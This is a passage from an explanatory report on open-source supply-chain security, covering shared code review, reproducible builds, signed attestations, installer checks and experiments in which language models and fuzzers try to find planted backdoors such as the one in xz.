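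A high score indicates an opportunity for attack, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it, and a small, honest project will often score badly simply because it is small. There is also little to test the score against. Yan and colleagues applied it to xz, which did badly on several measures, but they had modelled the score on that attack. The score is based on the repository and leaves out the release archive, where the xz attacker put the decisive script. The 253 packages that Yan and colleagues had to drop for lack of a GitHub repository have no score. Some of those projects may get excellent review on a mailing list, and some may get none.

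### Sharing reviews between users

Many companies and projects depend on the same packages, so they could divide up the reading. In 2018 the Rust developer behind the blog dpc.pw began a system called Crev on that idea. Its Rust version, cargo-crev, lets developers review the packages they use, then sign and publish the reviews. Each user names reviewers they trust, those reviewers name others, and the tool follows this web of trust to determine whose reviews the user accepts, so no central authority is needed. In principle, a little reading by each developer would add up to good coverage of everything.

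The author was satisfied with the software but lost heart around 2020 because developers had no time. Even superficial review is slow, and it is less satisfying than writing something new. The author thought it was too much to ask overloaded volunteers to take on another unpaid duty, and has since added AI reviews to fill the gap. This is one person's account, but it fits the surveys. In this account, the problem is a shortage of labour, which a better tool for sharing reviews does not fix.

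Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, introduced a similar tool, cargo-vet, in 2022, but built it for organisations whose staff already have to check what they ship. A project stores its audits alongside its code. When a developer adds or updates a package, the tool reports a failure unless the project or an organisation it has chosen to trust has audited that package. A reviewer can certify a whole version or only the changes since an audited version, which saves most of the reading on routine updates. The two standard grades are for code that is safe to run on a developer's machine and, more strictly, code that is safe to ship to users. Google, Mozilla, the Bytecode Alliance and the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, all publish audits that others can import.

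cargo-vet comes closer to routine independent review than anything else that people do by hand. The reviewers come from outside the project, they read the package that the registry serves instead of the repository, and they publish the result. Their audits refer to a version number and not a hash, but this matters less on the Rust registry, which does not let anyone replace a version after publication.

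Coverage is the weak point. cargo-vet exempts the packages a project already uses, so that the project can start without auditing hundreds of them at once. A project can therefore pass every check when nobody has read most of its dependencies. The tool also prints how many packages are fully audited, partly audited and exempt. These counts are much more informative than a pass, but they cover only that project's dependencies, not the whole registry. Organisations audit the packages they use, so a critical package gets reviewed if a company with spare staff needs it.

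### AI-written patches in 2026

Reviewers also have more to read. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026) reported that 59% of maintainers were seeing more contributions since generative AI arrived, and 69% in large projects. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low quality, or 31% in large projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that the survey sampled 234 contributors and maintainers, and that maintainers of large projects now worry more about burnout than about the code. About a quarter of maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code, and about one contributor in five never mentioned using AI.

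The 25% is an impression, not a count, and it is not the share that AI wrote. Many AI-written patches are good, and those need review too. Respondents who used AI said that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. If contributors use the time they save to write twice as many changes, and reviewers spend 40% less time on each, total review time rises by a fifth.

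*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, output has risen and human review comments per line of code have fallen. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this is weaker evidence of declining review than it looks. Cases where a reviewer stops reviewing are stronger evidence.

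Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, reviews changes to the part of the Linux kernel that allocates memory to programs. In November 2026 Stoakes told the kernel's mailing list that the volume of AI-generated patches left no time to review code outside the areas Stoakes maintains. This was not a resignation, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* makes it sound like one. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes the message, along with Stoakes's remark that AI-written work had gone from weekly to daily to "half of what I see in review". The kernel lost the extra review that an expert did outside Stoakes's own areas, which is the kind of review the many-eyes saying relies on.

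Torvalds sounded more hopeful the same week. The period for adding new work to Linux 7.4 had been the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), and the test version that followed was also large, partly because of AI fixes. But the lead developer of eBPF, which runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel, had told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve, though most other areas were not yet getting fixes faster than reports.

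That doesn't contradict Stoakes. Torvalds was comparing fixes with bug reports, and somebody has to review each fix, so a project can wear out its reviewers by working through its backlog of bugs.

### Who pays, and who has to check

Open source brings in a lot of money, but very unevenly. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. It reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. These totals don't show how much went to review, and most users of open source pay nothing.

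Some funds aim at security. Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega under OpenSSF in 2022 with $5 million. Its Alpha half funds the most important projects and the foundations behind them, and its Omega half was meant to run automated checks on a long list of others. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began the same year with government money, pays for maintenance of basic components, and the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arranges professional audits. These funds are useful, and the surveys suggest that paying maintainers changes how they work. But grants mostly pay for staff, tools and single audits, and none of these funds set out to have an outsider check every release of a fixed list of projects.

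The companies that ship the software have more reason to check it than anyone else, but they don't do so consistently. In summer 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 58% were shipping code faster than security review could keep up. Teams reviewed indirect dependencies, the packages that their own packages depend on, only about half the time. Its writer runs ActiveState, which sponsored the survey, but the foundation's own summary, *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), reports similar findings and adds that false alarms from scanning tools raise workloads by 30%.

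European law will soon make some of this checking compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, applies to nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. Their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They will then have to exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including open-source ones. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they will have to tell whoever maintains it and share the fix if they have written one.

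Volunteers who publish code without a business behind it have no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have light duties, such as keeping a security policy, and regulators cannot fine them.

The Act should increase checking, but it doesn't require manufacturers to share it. They must keep their documentation for regulators but need not publish it, so a hundred companies could examine the same library and leave no public record. The maintainer would hear only from those that found something. If a hundred companies reported the same flaw, even with some fixes attached, the maintainer would face the same problem as the kernel security list.

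One article of the Act could help with this by empowering the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes. Developers, users or third parties could use these to assess whether an open-source product meets some or all of the Act's requirements. These attestations would be security assessments, unlike the signed build records that are also called attestations. Manufacturers could then pay for one shared assessment instead of many private ones. However, the article sets no deadline or source of funding. It also leaves open whether an assessment would apply to one release or to a whole project, and users would learn about the file they are installing only if it applied to a specific release.

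## What reproducible builds and signed attestations prove

Reviewing a release helps the people who install the software only if their copy was built from the code that the reviewers read. In *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, the security company Trail of Bits (2025) notes that auditing a public repository is meaningless if the package was built from code that never appeared there. Reproducible builds and attestations both address this problem. Anyone can check a reproducible build by repeating it and comparing the results, whereas checking an attestation means relying on a signed statement from whoever did the build.

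### Rebuilding a program to check it

Compiling the same source twice often gives two slightly different files. The time of the build may end up inside the program, or the build tool may pack files in whatever order the disk returned them. These differences don't affect what the program does, but each one changes the hash, so a project must remove them all to make its builds reproducible.

Reproducing a build first requires the same inputs: the source, compiler, libraries and build instructions. When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it saves a list of the exact software versions present. But inputs are easy to miss. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a developer whose rebuild of grep, a text-search program, didn't match, although Arch Linux's rebuilding service had reported a match. The build was fetching translations from the internet, so the result depended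 on when it ran.

Next, the project removes anything that varies between builds even when the inputs are the same. Build tools can use an agreed date instead of the current time and sort files before packing them. Dates are the usual cause of variation. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the slides of a talk to Debian developers, lists "timestamps" six times among the common causes, followed by the folder in which the build ran and "all the rest".

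A second party then repeats the build. For Debian, a program called rebuilderd reads the saved list, installs the same versions in a fresh minimal system, compiles the package and compares the result with the file on Debian's download server. If the hashes don't match, a tool called diffoscope can unpack both files and show where they differ.

A match rules out tampering that affected only one of the builds. The implant in the SolarWinds case altered the program on the company's own build system, so a second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it usually has a harmless cause such as a stray timestamp. As long as hundreds of packages fail for such reasons, a failure is poor evidence of an attack and few people will look into it. This is a good reason to push the match rate as close to 100% as possible, since failures would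 then be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

Users still have to trust whoever did the rebuilding. Levsen, appealing in slides for more people to run rebuilders, asks, "Do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which Debian's package manager installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. If the user sets the threshold at three out of five, an attacker has to control three rebuilders as well as the original build, and packages can still be installed when two rebuilders are out of service. Every dependency has to meet the threshold too, so one package that nobody can reproduce may block the installation of many others.

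A rebuild also can't show that the original build used the right tools. Muto and Suzaki warn, in a paper whose abstract appears in the June report, that people may reproduce a compromised build without noticing. Rebuilders who all use the same corrupted build tool will produce the same corrupted program. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) showed that this tool need not be a compiler.

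### How much software people can rebuild

According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), since 9 May 2026 the project has blocked new packages from "testing", the branch that becomes its next stable release, if its rebuilders cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a package already in testing unreproducible.

According to Levsen, Debian's reproducibility rule lets packages that were already unreproducible stay in testing for now, and the release team can lift a block on request. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, confirmed in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions and hoped their number would fall. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* makes the rule sound broader, describing the block as applying to any package that fails the check.

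It's FOSS also reports that 98.29% of architecture-independent packages in testing could be reproduced, with 23,731 passing and 414 failing. These packages contain files that work on any type of processor, such as scripts and documentation. A compiled library like liblzma is architecture-dependent, and Levsen's figure for packages compiled for ordinary PCs was 97.2%.

Both figures are very high, but the rate for security updates to the current stable release is much lower, at 82.7% on PCs. Only 15 source packages account for the shortfall, so the rate could improve quickly. The shortfall still matters because people install security updates in the greatest hurry.

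A dashboard from Reproducible Builds has a lower figure for Debian testing, 95.2%, because it comes from a harsher test that compiles each package under deliberately varied conditions to find anything that could change the result. The 98.29% and 97.2% figures come from repeating Debian's own build conditions. Gevers acknowledges that some people call this the "easy" test, but argues that it is the one that matters to users because it covers the files they install. It is also the only one of the two tests that could reveal a compromised build machine at Debian.

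Results elsewhere vary widely. The June report covers Nix, a system for building and installing software. The July report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) summarises studies of PyPI and of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps.

| Collection | Packages that people tried to rebuild | Bit-for-bit identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian testing | Architecture-independent packages, May 2026 | 98.29% |
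| Debian testing | Packages for ordinary PCs, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian stable | Security updates for ordinary PCs, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| Nix | Packages from 2024 | Up to 93% |
| F-Droid | App versions that had matched when first published | 94% of the 83% that still compiled |
| PyPI | Popular releases, with Google's OSS Rebuild | 19.1% of rebuilds |
| PyPI | Popular releases, with a tool called macaron | 15.4% of rebuilds |

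A build that was once reproducible may not stay that way. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, and could still confirm only about 78% of them. When a build failed outright, the cause was usually a dependency that was no longer available. Rebuilding is therefore best done on the day of release, when it also helps users most.

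The poor results on PyPI aren't a sign of widespread tampering, because most language registries historically controlled neither the build environment nor the record of where a package came from, as *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains. *No Snake Oil* therefore also tested a more forgiving comparison. Its tool applies rules that strip out differences considered harmless, then compares what is left. When the two builds had started from equivalent source, this established a match for 60.2% of the macaron rebuilds and 78.9% of those from OSS Rebuild. Such matches are much more common than matching hashes, but they are weaker evidence because the user also has to trust the rules, and a rule that is too generous could remove signs of tampering along with the harmless differences.

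### What an attestation contains

An attestation takes much less work than a rebuild because the build service can create it while the build runs. It relies on a digital signature. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet security, calls signatures the approach to authenticating software that everyone comes up with. A signature shows which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, which is useful because a download often passes through several companies' servers before reaching the user.

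An attestation records how a file was made, which a signature alone does not. In the widely used in-toto format, a statement consists of the file's name and hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For a build, the claim typically covers the repository and commit, the build instructions, and the service that ran them. Developers usually call this record provenance.

Sigstore, a free signing service, spares projects the nuisance of storing and protecting signing keys. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate linking that identity to a newly made key and expiring after about ten minutes. The build service signs the statement, throws the key away, and records the signature in a public log. Nobody can change or delete an old entry unnoticed, because the log's current hash depends on every earlier entry and outsiders can keep copies of past hashes. A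 project can search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. The log doesn't prevent false signatures, but an attacker who wants users to accept one has to leave a public trace.

To check an attestation, a program computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the statement. It then verifies the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Finally, it must compare the repository and build service in the statement with the ones the user expected. People can easily forget this last comparison, but without it the other checks prove little, because anyone can get a valid attestation for their own repository.

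SLSA grades how much a build attestation is worth:

| Build level | What the level requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Interference during the build, including by people in the project |

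These levels cover only the build. SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires a second trusted person to review every change. That would be useful evidence that a review took place, though not an independent review.

npm has supported provenance since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, in both cases for projects that publish from a supported build service. It can stop real attacks. In the two npm attacks of 2025, the attackers published with stolen credentials. If the projects had always released from one build service and installers had insisted on its attestation, a direct upload would have failed the check.

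Reproducible Builds (2025) reported the launch of OSS Rebuild, through which Google rebuilds published packages without waiting for projects to opt in. Google removes differences it considers harmless, then signs an attestation if the rebuilt package matches the published one. This combines reproducible builds with signed attestations, because someone outside the project signs only after repeating the build.

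Ordinary provenance requires users to trust the company that runs the build service. *Kettle* (2026), by Arko and Asad, proposes reducing that trust by running the build in a sealed part of the processor, so that the hardware signs the record and the operator cannot forge it. Bastin and Galowicz, in another paper covered in the June report, argue that independent rebuilding gives a stronger guarantee against tampering than provenance alone. They are probably right where rebuilding works, because an attestation is only as trustworthy as its signer, and a rebuild tests what the signer attested to. For most PyPI projects, though, an attestation is still the only evidence they can realistically provide.

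### Who checks the evidence

Python packaging would need several changes before outsiders could rebuild packages routinely. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that a package file does not record where its source came from. An attestation can record this, but it is separate from the package, and only some projects publish one. Ready-to-install packages have a place to list the build tools, but source archives do not. PyPI also has no way for companies that rebuild a package to report the result.

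Cannon suggests that trusted companies, many of which will be rebuilding packages for their own use anyway, should tell PyPI when a rebuild matches the published file. PyPI could then label the file as independently reproduced, and installers could prefer such files. Cannon wants the label to remain a perk, so that it doesn't shame projects whose tools can't produce reproducible packages. PyPI could collect the results of independent reviews in the same way, since a review, like a rebuild, applies to a specific file identified by its hash.

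Evidence achieves little if installers ignore it, and most do. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) reports tests that Trail of Bits published in October. Ryan had 25 package managers install from a simulated registry that inserted malicious code into genuine packages. An attack counted as successful if the sample project ran the code.

Only Go's package manager and vcpkg, which is for C and C++, verified every package they downloaded. Another nine, including npm and Rust's Cargo, did so if the project had a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each dependency. Five needed extra steps from the developer, and the other nine either did not check packages against a lockfile or had no suitable one. A lockfile protects only later downloads, because its hashes usually come from whatever the registry served the first time.

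The results for signatures were worse. Only Go verified them by default. Six others, including npm, could do so after configuration. Nine, including pip, the standard Python installer, had missing or incomplete checks. The attestations on npm and PyPI are therefore mainly useful to researchers and security teams who look for them. None of the 25 was a Linux distribution's own package manager, and Debian's has checked signatures by default for many years.

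Go does well because its developers made checking automatic. Google's *supply chain security for go part 2* (2023) describes how the package manager checks downloads against a global database of the hashes of publicly available Go packages. Someone who takes over a download server therefore can't give one user a different file from the one everyone else gets.

Ryan tests the case of a compromised registry. In the npm attacks of 2025, by contrast, the registry worked properly, and a hash check would have passed. Ryan argues that attackers will move on to registries if developers' accounts become harder to steal. Testing for this is a sensible precaution, but hash checks would not protect against a malicious maintainer.

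### The xz release under each check

Suppose all these checks had been running in February 2024, when Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0. The backdoor's hidden code was in test files in the repository, but the altered script that activated it was only in the release archive.

| Check | What it compares | Result for xz 5.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the archive | The archive and the maintainer's key | Valid |
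| Attestation signed by the maintainer | The archive's hash and the project's name | Valid and true |
| Hash check by the package manager | The download and the recorded hash | Match, because everyone got the same archive |
| Rebuild from the archive | Two programs compiled from the same archive | Match |
| Comparison of archive and repository | Two sets of source files | Altered script visible among dozens of harmless differences |
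| Rebuild from the repository | A program compiled from the archive and one compiled from the repository | Probably different |

The first four checks would have passed because they all start from the archive without testing it, and the archive was already bad. Debian's new rule would not have helped either. It tests whether Debian's package matches what Debian's copy of the source produces when built. For xz, that copy was Tan's archive, so version 5.6.0 would presumably have passed.

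A stricter kind of attestation would have made the attack harder. If distributions had accepted only archives built from a public commit at SLSA build level 2 or 3, a hosted service would have had to make the archive, and Tan would have had to commit the altered script publicly, at greater risk of being caught.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have turned up the altered script along with many harmless files. Li, Jiang and colleagues, whose paper appears in the July report, call such differences "packaging noise" and separate phantom files from files whose contents have changed. A reviewer has to check both kinds.

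Even finding the right commit to compare can be a problem on PyPI. In the same study, version labels led to the right commit for 85% of 2,984 popular packages. For the rest, auditors relying on labels would have had over 10.3 million commits to search. Matching file contents instead cut the total to under 65,000.

The method in the last row of the table avoids most of the noise. Malka's proposal for NixOS, a Linux distribution, is to compile the program from the archive and again from the repository, then compare the two results. Generated files can differ a great deal without changing the compiled program, so a difference between the compiled programs deserves attention. The test requires the program to be reproducible. It would probably have exposed the xz backdoor if it had copied the conditions in which distributions built xz. It would not have identified the cause of the difference,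 and somebody would still have had to reject an innocent explanation for it.

None of the checks would have flagged the test files. Tan committed them openly and the archive contained the same files, so valid signatures and matching hashes would have confirmed only that they were exactly what a maintainer had committed.

So even if every step from the commit to the installed program is verified, a reviewer still has to determine whether that exact commit, including its build instructions and data files, contains a serious flaw or anything its authors have hidden.

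## Experiments on finding deliberately planted code

Nobody knows how many real backdoors reviewers have missed, so researchers test a tool on malicious code they planted themselves or on known attacks, and measure its recall, the share it finds. They also run it on clean code to count false alarms. Several teams have tested language models this way since 2025. Recall ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the planted code stood out from the surrounding code.

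### Comparing two compiled versions

Malka's proposed check for xz would show that two compiled programs differ, but somebody would still have to work out what the difference does. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the related task of comparing a compiled program with its previous version. This comparison covers everything that went into the build, including a script that exists only in the release archive.

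A compiled program consists of machine instructions, often without the names that programmers gave its functions (blocks of code that each do one job). A decompiler first turns the instructions back into something resembling C. Another tool matches up the functions in the program's two versions and drops those that haven't changed. A model then summarizes each remaining function, starting with those that call no others, so that it has summaries of the parts when it reaches a function that uses them.

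The model also rates each function as none, low, medium or high in five categories. Two are about what the function does: sensitive behaviour (B), such as opening a network connection, and sensitive resources (R), such as system files. The other three are about the harm it could do to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). A formula modelled on the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities turns the ratings into a score from 0 to about 10:

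S = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − R)

M = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

score = 5.3 × S + 6.1 × M, rounded up to one decimal place, or 0 if M = 0

The four ratings count as 0, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6 for B and R, and as 0, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.56 for the other three. A function with high ratings for B, R and C and none for the rest would have S = 0.84, M = 0.56 and a score of 7.9. Finally, the model receives the five or ten highest-scoring functions and labels the whole update malicious or benign.

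For the test, Udeshi and colleagues collected 104 versions of six open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the compression program gzip. This gave them 98 pairs of consecutive versions. They compared each older version with the clean newer version and with three infected copies of the newer version, one containing ransomware, one a remote-access tool and one a program for attacking other servers. That made 392 comparisons, 294 of them with malware.

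GPT-5 mini did best, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.64, when it was given the top five functions and the project's own list of changes. The two smaller models that completed the whole task had recalls between 0.29 and 0.42. The precision is less impressive than it looks because three-quarters of the updates were infected, and flagging every update would have given a precision of 0.75. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini flagged three to five of the 98 clean updates, a false alarm rate of about 4%. The model also missed more than a third of the updates that contained an entire malware program.

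Many of the misses seem to have come from the final verdict. GPT-5 mini typically scored the injected functions about three points higher than the original ones, so they usually stood out. When GPT-5 mini gave the verdict instead of the weaker GPT-5 nano, using nano's summaries, recall rose from around a third to 0.39–0.47. A ranked list could therefore be useful even if the verdict is unreliable, because an average comparison had 117 changed functions and a person can read the top five.

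### The same method on xz

Udeshi and colleagues then compared the liblzma library from xz 5.6.0, the first version with the backdoor, with the one from 5.4.7. The two differed in 79 functions. GPT-5, which they had left out of the main test because of its cost, flagged the update as malicious whether it used its own summaries or GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini flagged the update when it used GPT-5's summaries but labelled it benign when it used its own. Both models had ranked the two backdoor functions among their top five.

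This result is encouraging because the method needed neither the trigger for the backdoor nor any suspicion of the maintainer. But the test covered only one update, and there was no clean xz update for comparison to show whether GPT-5 would have flagged that too. GPT-5 also came out in August 2025, after more than a year of articles about xz, and its training data almost certainly included some of them. Its summaries don't name the attack, but they describe an odd write to memory and call the code "atypical for liblzma", which suggests that the model was working from the code. Training on articles about the attack could still have made a malicious verdict more likely, and a single test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

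The method would have had nothing to find in a library compiled from the repository.

### Running the program instead of reading it

Lily, the fuzzing tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built, makes a good comparison because it uses no language model. It monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Lily first runs the new version of a program on inputs saved from earlier testing and records which combinations of system calls occur, treating these as normal. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a combination that Lily hasn't recorded, Lily runs the same input on the old version and raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that combination.

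Both conditions in the rule are needed to keep false alarms low. On safe releases, flagging all new behaviour would have raised a false alarm in 58% of runs, and flagging all atypical behaviour would have done so in 20%. Flagging only behaviour that was both new and atypical did so in 4.3%.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, three with real backdoors and ten with backdoors that researchers had made for a benchmark. They ran each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on 432 safe commits.

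Detection on releases varied widely by program. Lily caught the backdoors in seven programs every time, but those in libpng, libsndfile and ProFTPD only about 40% of the time. Older versions of these three had immature harnesses, the small programs that pass test inputs to the code. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two libsndfile releases that Lily flagged in every run. A distribution would presumably investigate each of those releases only once.

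The claim that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks is better supported for some than for others. Lily caught the vsFTPd backdoor in every run and the first malicious PHP commit in 16 of 20. It caught the ProFTPD backdoor in 14 of 20 runs in the first test, and in 34 of 80 across the releases that distributions had shipped. Repeating the ten-minute run would help, since Lily found every planted backdoor at least once in 20 attempts, but each extra run could also raise a false alarm.

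xz was not among the 13 programs, and Lily would probably have missed its backdoor. Lily has to trigger a backdoor to see it, and random inputs would practically never contain a valid signature from the attacker's secret key.

An alarm from Lily comes with better evidence than a model's verdict, because it includes the input that triggered the suspicious behaviour and points to the lines responsible. For vsFTPd, these were seven of the 1,407 changed lines, and even when releases differed by two million lines, the reports averaged about a dozen lines or fewer. But Lily works only on programs that somebody has prepared for fuzzing. In a sample of 337 commits, ten minutes of fuzzing reached about 32% of the relevant code on average. Lily also can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version.

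Another approach is to judge the contributor. Kokkonis and colleagues describe a tool by Ganz and colleagues that looks for unusual behaviour in a project's Git history. It caught 15 of 19 attacks but had an average false alarm rate of 10.75%, which would be hard to manage in a busy project.

### Searching a compiled program from scratch

Udeshi's method and Lily both start from an older version assumed to be clean. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested AI agents without one. They planted backdoors by hand in open-source network software, such as the web server lighttpd and the address server dnsmasq, compiled it, and gave the agents only the compiled program and some free analysis tools. To score, an agent had to detect the backdoor and, in most tasks, give the exact location of the function that contained it.

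In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of these tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the approach was not ready for production, and noted that a skilled human could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily.

Their best example of a miss is in dnsmasq, where they had added seven lines that ran commands arriving in a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the call that ran the commands, but classified the call as normal script support without checking where the commands came from. GPT-5 mini had made a similar error with xz, ranking the right functions highly and then clearing the update. In both cases, a person reading the model's working notes might have reached a better verdict than the model did.

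Quesma's public scoreboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached a 49% detection rate, with a false alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, on its highest effort setting, reached 46% with no false alarms. With only 33 tasks, the test can have included few clean programs, but the result shows that a high detection rate need not come with constant false alarms.

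The setting made a large difference, as GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 9% without it. Udeshi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 models on low effort in the main test, so they may have underestimated the models' abilities. GPT-5, which flagged xz, scored 2% on Quesma's scoreboard. The tasks differ, because the xz test had already narrowed the search to 79 functions and didn't require an exact location, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into the xz result.

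Thorough AI review is affordable for a short list of critical packages. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, 98 runs with that model cost $420, or a little over $4 each, and took 45 minutes on average. The larger expense would be reviewers' time if a quarter of the clean programs produced a report that somebody had to disprove.

Stronger models have since overtaken all the models tested. The newest on the scoreboard are versions of GPT-5.4, and neither Quesma nor Udeshi and colleagues appear to have published a rerun with the models of late 2026. Scores rose steeply, from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, so a rerun would probably show a clear improvement. But that isn't certain, because GPT-5.4 on its highest setting scored only 18%, well below the older GPT-5.2-Codex.

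Two tests from August 2026 are indirectly relevant. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) found that agents still struggled with compiled programs despite strong skills with source code. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out what a program does. Experts wrote its 19 programs for the test, so that none would be in any model's training data, and included more than ten kinds of protection against analysis. Open-source projects publish their source and have no reason to protect their programs like this, so a reviewer of a normal release has a much easier job.

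AI reviewers can miss planted code even when they have the source code. In *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), AI reviewers that read each pull request separately caught 50–60% of the 208 attacks planted in ten real projects.

### Malicious packages in the language registries

The results are much better for malicious packages on npm and PyPI. Most of these are small packages written only to do harm, such as stealing passwords, so they contain little legitimate code that could hide the malicious part. Papers on detecting them usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Package detectors often score above 0.9, while the best result on compiled updates, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.64, has an F1 of 0.77.

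An early system by Zahan and colleagues had a precision of 99% and an F1 of 97% on 5,115 npm packages, according to *MOLOT System Card* (2026), which describes a later detector. But Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, point out that Zahan's team tested only packages small enough to fit into a model's input. They estimate that more than one npm package in six would be too large even for newer models that accept longer inputs.

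Later systems therefore gave the model less to read. Wyss and colleagues gave the model only the changes in an update, after removing formatting and repeated code, which shortened the input by 95% on average. Their best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates, a false alarm rate of 0.4% compared with about 5% for the best earlier method. The analysis took 36 seconds per update on average. They also ran the system live on nearly 30,000 updates to popular packages.

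Only 46 of the 209 samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with the same type of malware added. The model caught all 46 real updates, which are a better test of how it would handle attacks like those on chalk and debug.

*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the input in another way. The tool finds the places where a program does something sensitive, such as running a command or sending data, and traces backwards to the code that affects them. A model, DeepSeek-V3, then judges only these extracts. In a pilot with 50 malicious JavaScript projects, the model missed 16% of the projects it could read in full, but only 2% when people had cut out the relevant code by hand. Across all five languages in the pilot, a quarter of the projects were too long for the model to read.

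In the main test, MalTotal had an average F1 of 93.1% over Python, JavaScript, Java, PHP and Go. Its false alarms were mostly legitimate tools for system administration or testing, which run commands much as malware does. It missed some malicious packages because the harmful part was outside the source files it analysed. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on 120,000 GitHub projects for $338 and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had reported. They had chosen projects with suspicious patterns of popularity, so malicious projects must be far rarer on GitHub as a whole.

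It is less clear how much of this success is due to language models. For Python, MalTotal's F1 was 96.3%, against 95.5% for the best of the eight earlier detectors that Zhao and colleagues tested. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found that the best combination of tools had an F1 of 97.02% with a language model and 95.15% without one. MalTotal's advantage was much larger in Java, PHP and Go, which only two of the earlier tools could handle, with F1 scores between 27.5% and 56.4%. Language models may also need less upkeep, since the npm comparison found that detectors trained on past malware need retraining about every quarter. It recommends screening every package with a fast tool, at under three seconds each, and using a language model to check the few that the tool flags.

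The choice of model also matters here. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models, mostly small open ones, in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Most models caught nearly all the malicious packages, but many also flagged safe ones. The test used only 10 malicious and 93 safe packages, so missing one malicious package lowers recall by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the better models means little.

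In a second, more solid test, the models had to identify what made each of 370 packages malicious. They had an F1 of 0.69 for the broad type of behaviour and 0.48 for the specific type. Ryan and colleagues advise using models only to pick out packages for a person to check. That seems right, at least for models of this size, because a correct alarm with a wrong explanation still takes up the maintainer's time.

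### Why real releases are harder

The table compares the main results. Two of the false alarm rates are worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Test | What the tool worked on | Planted code found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
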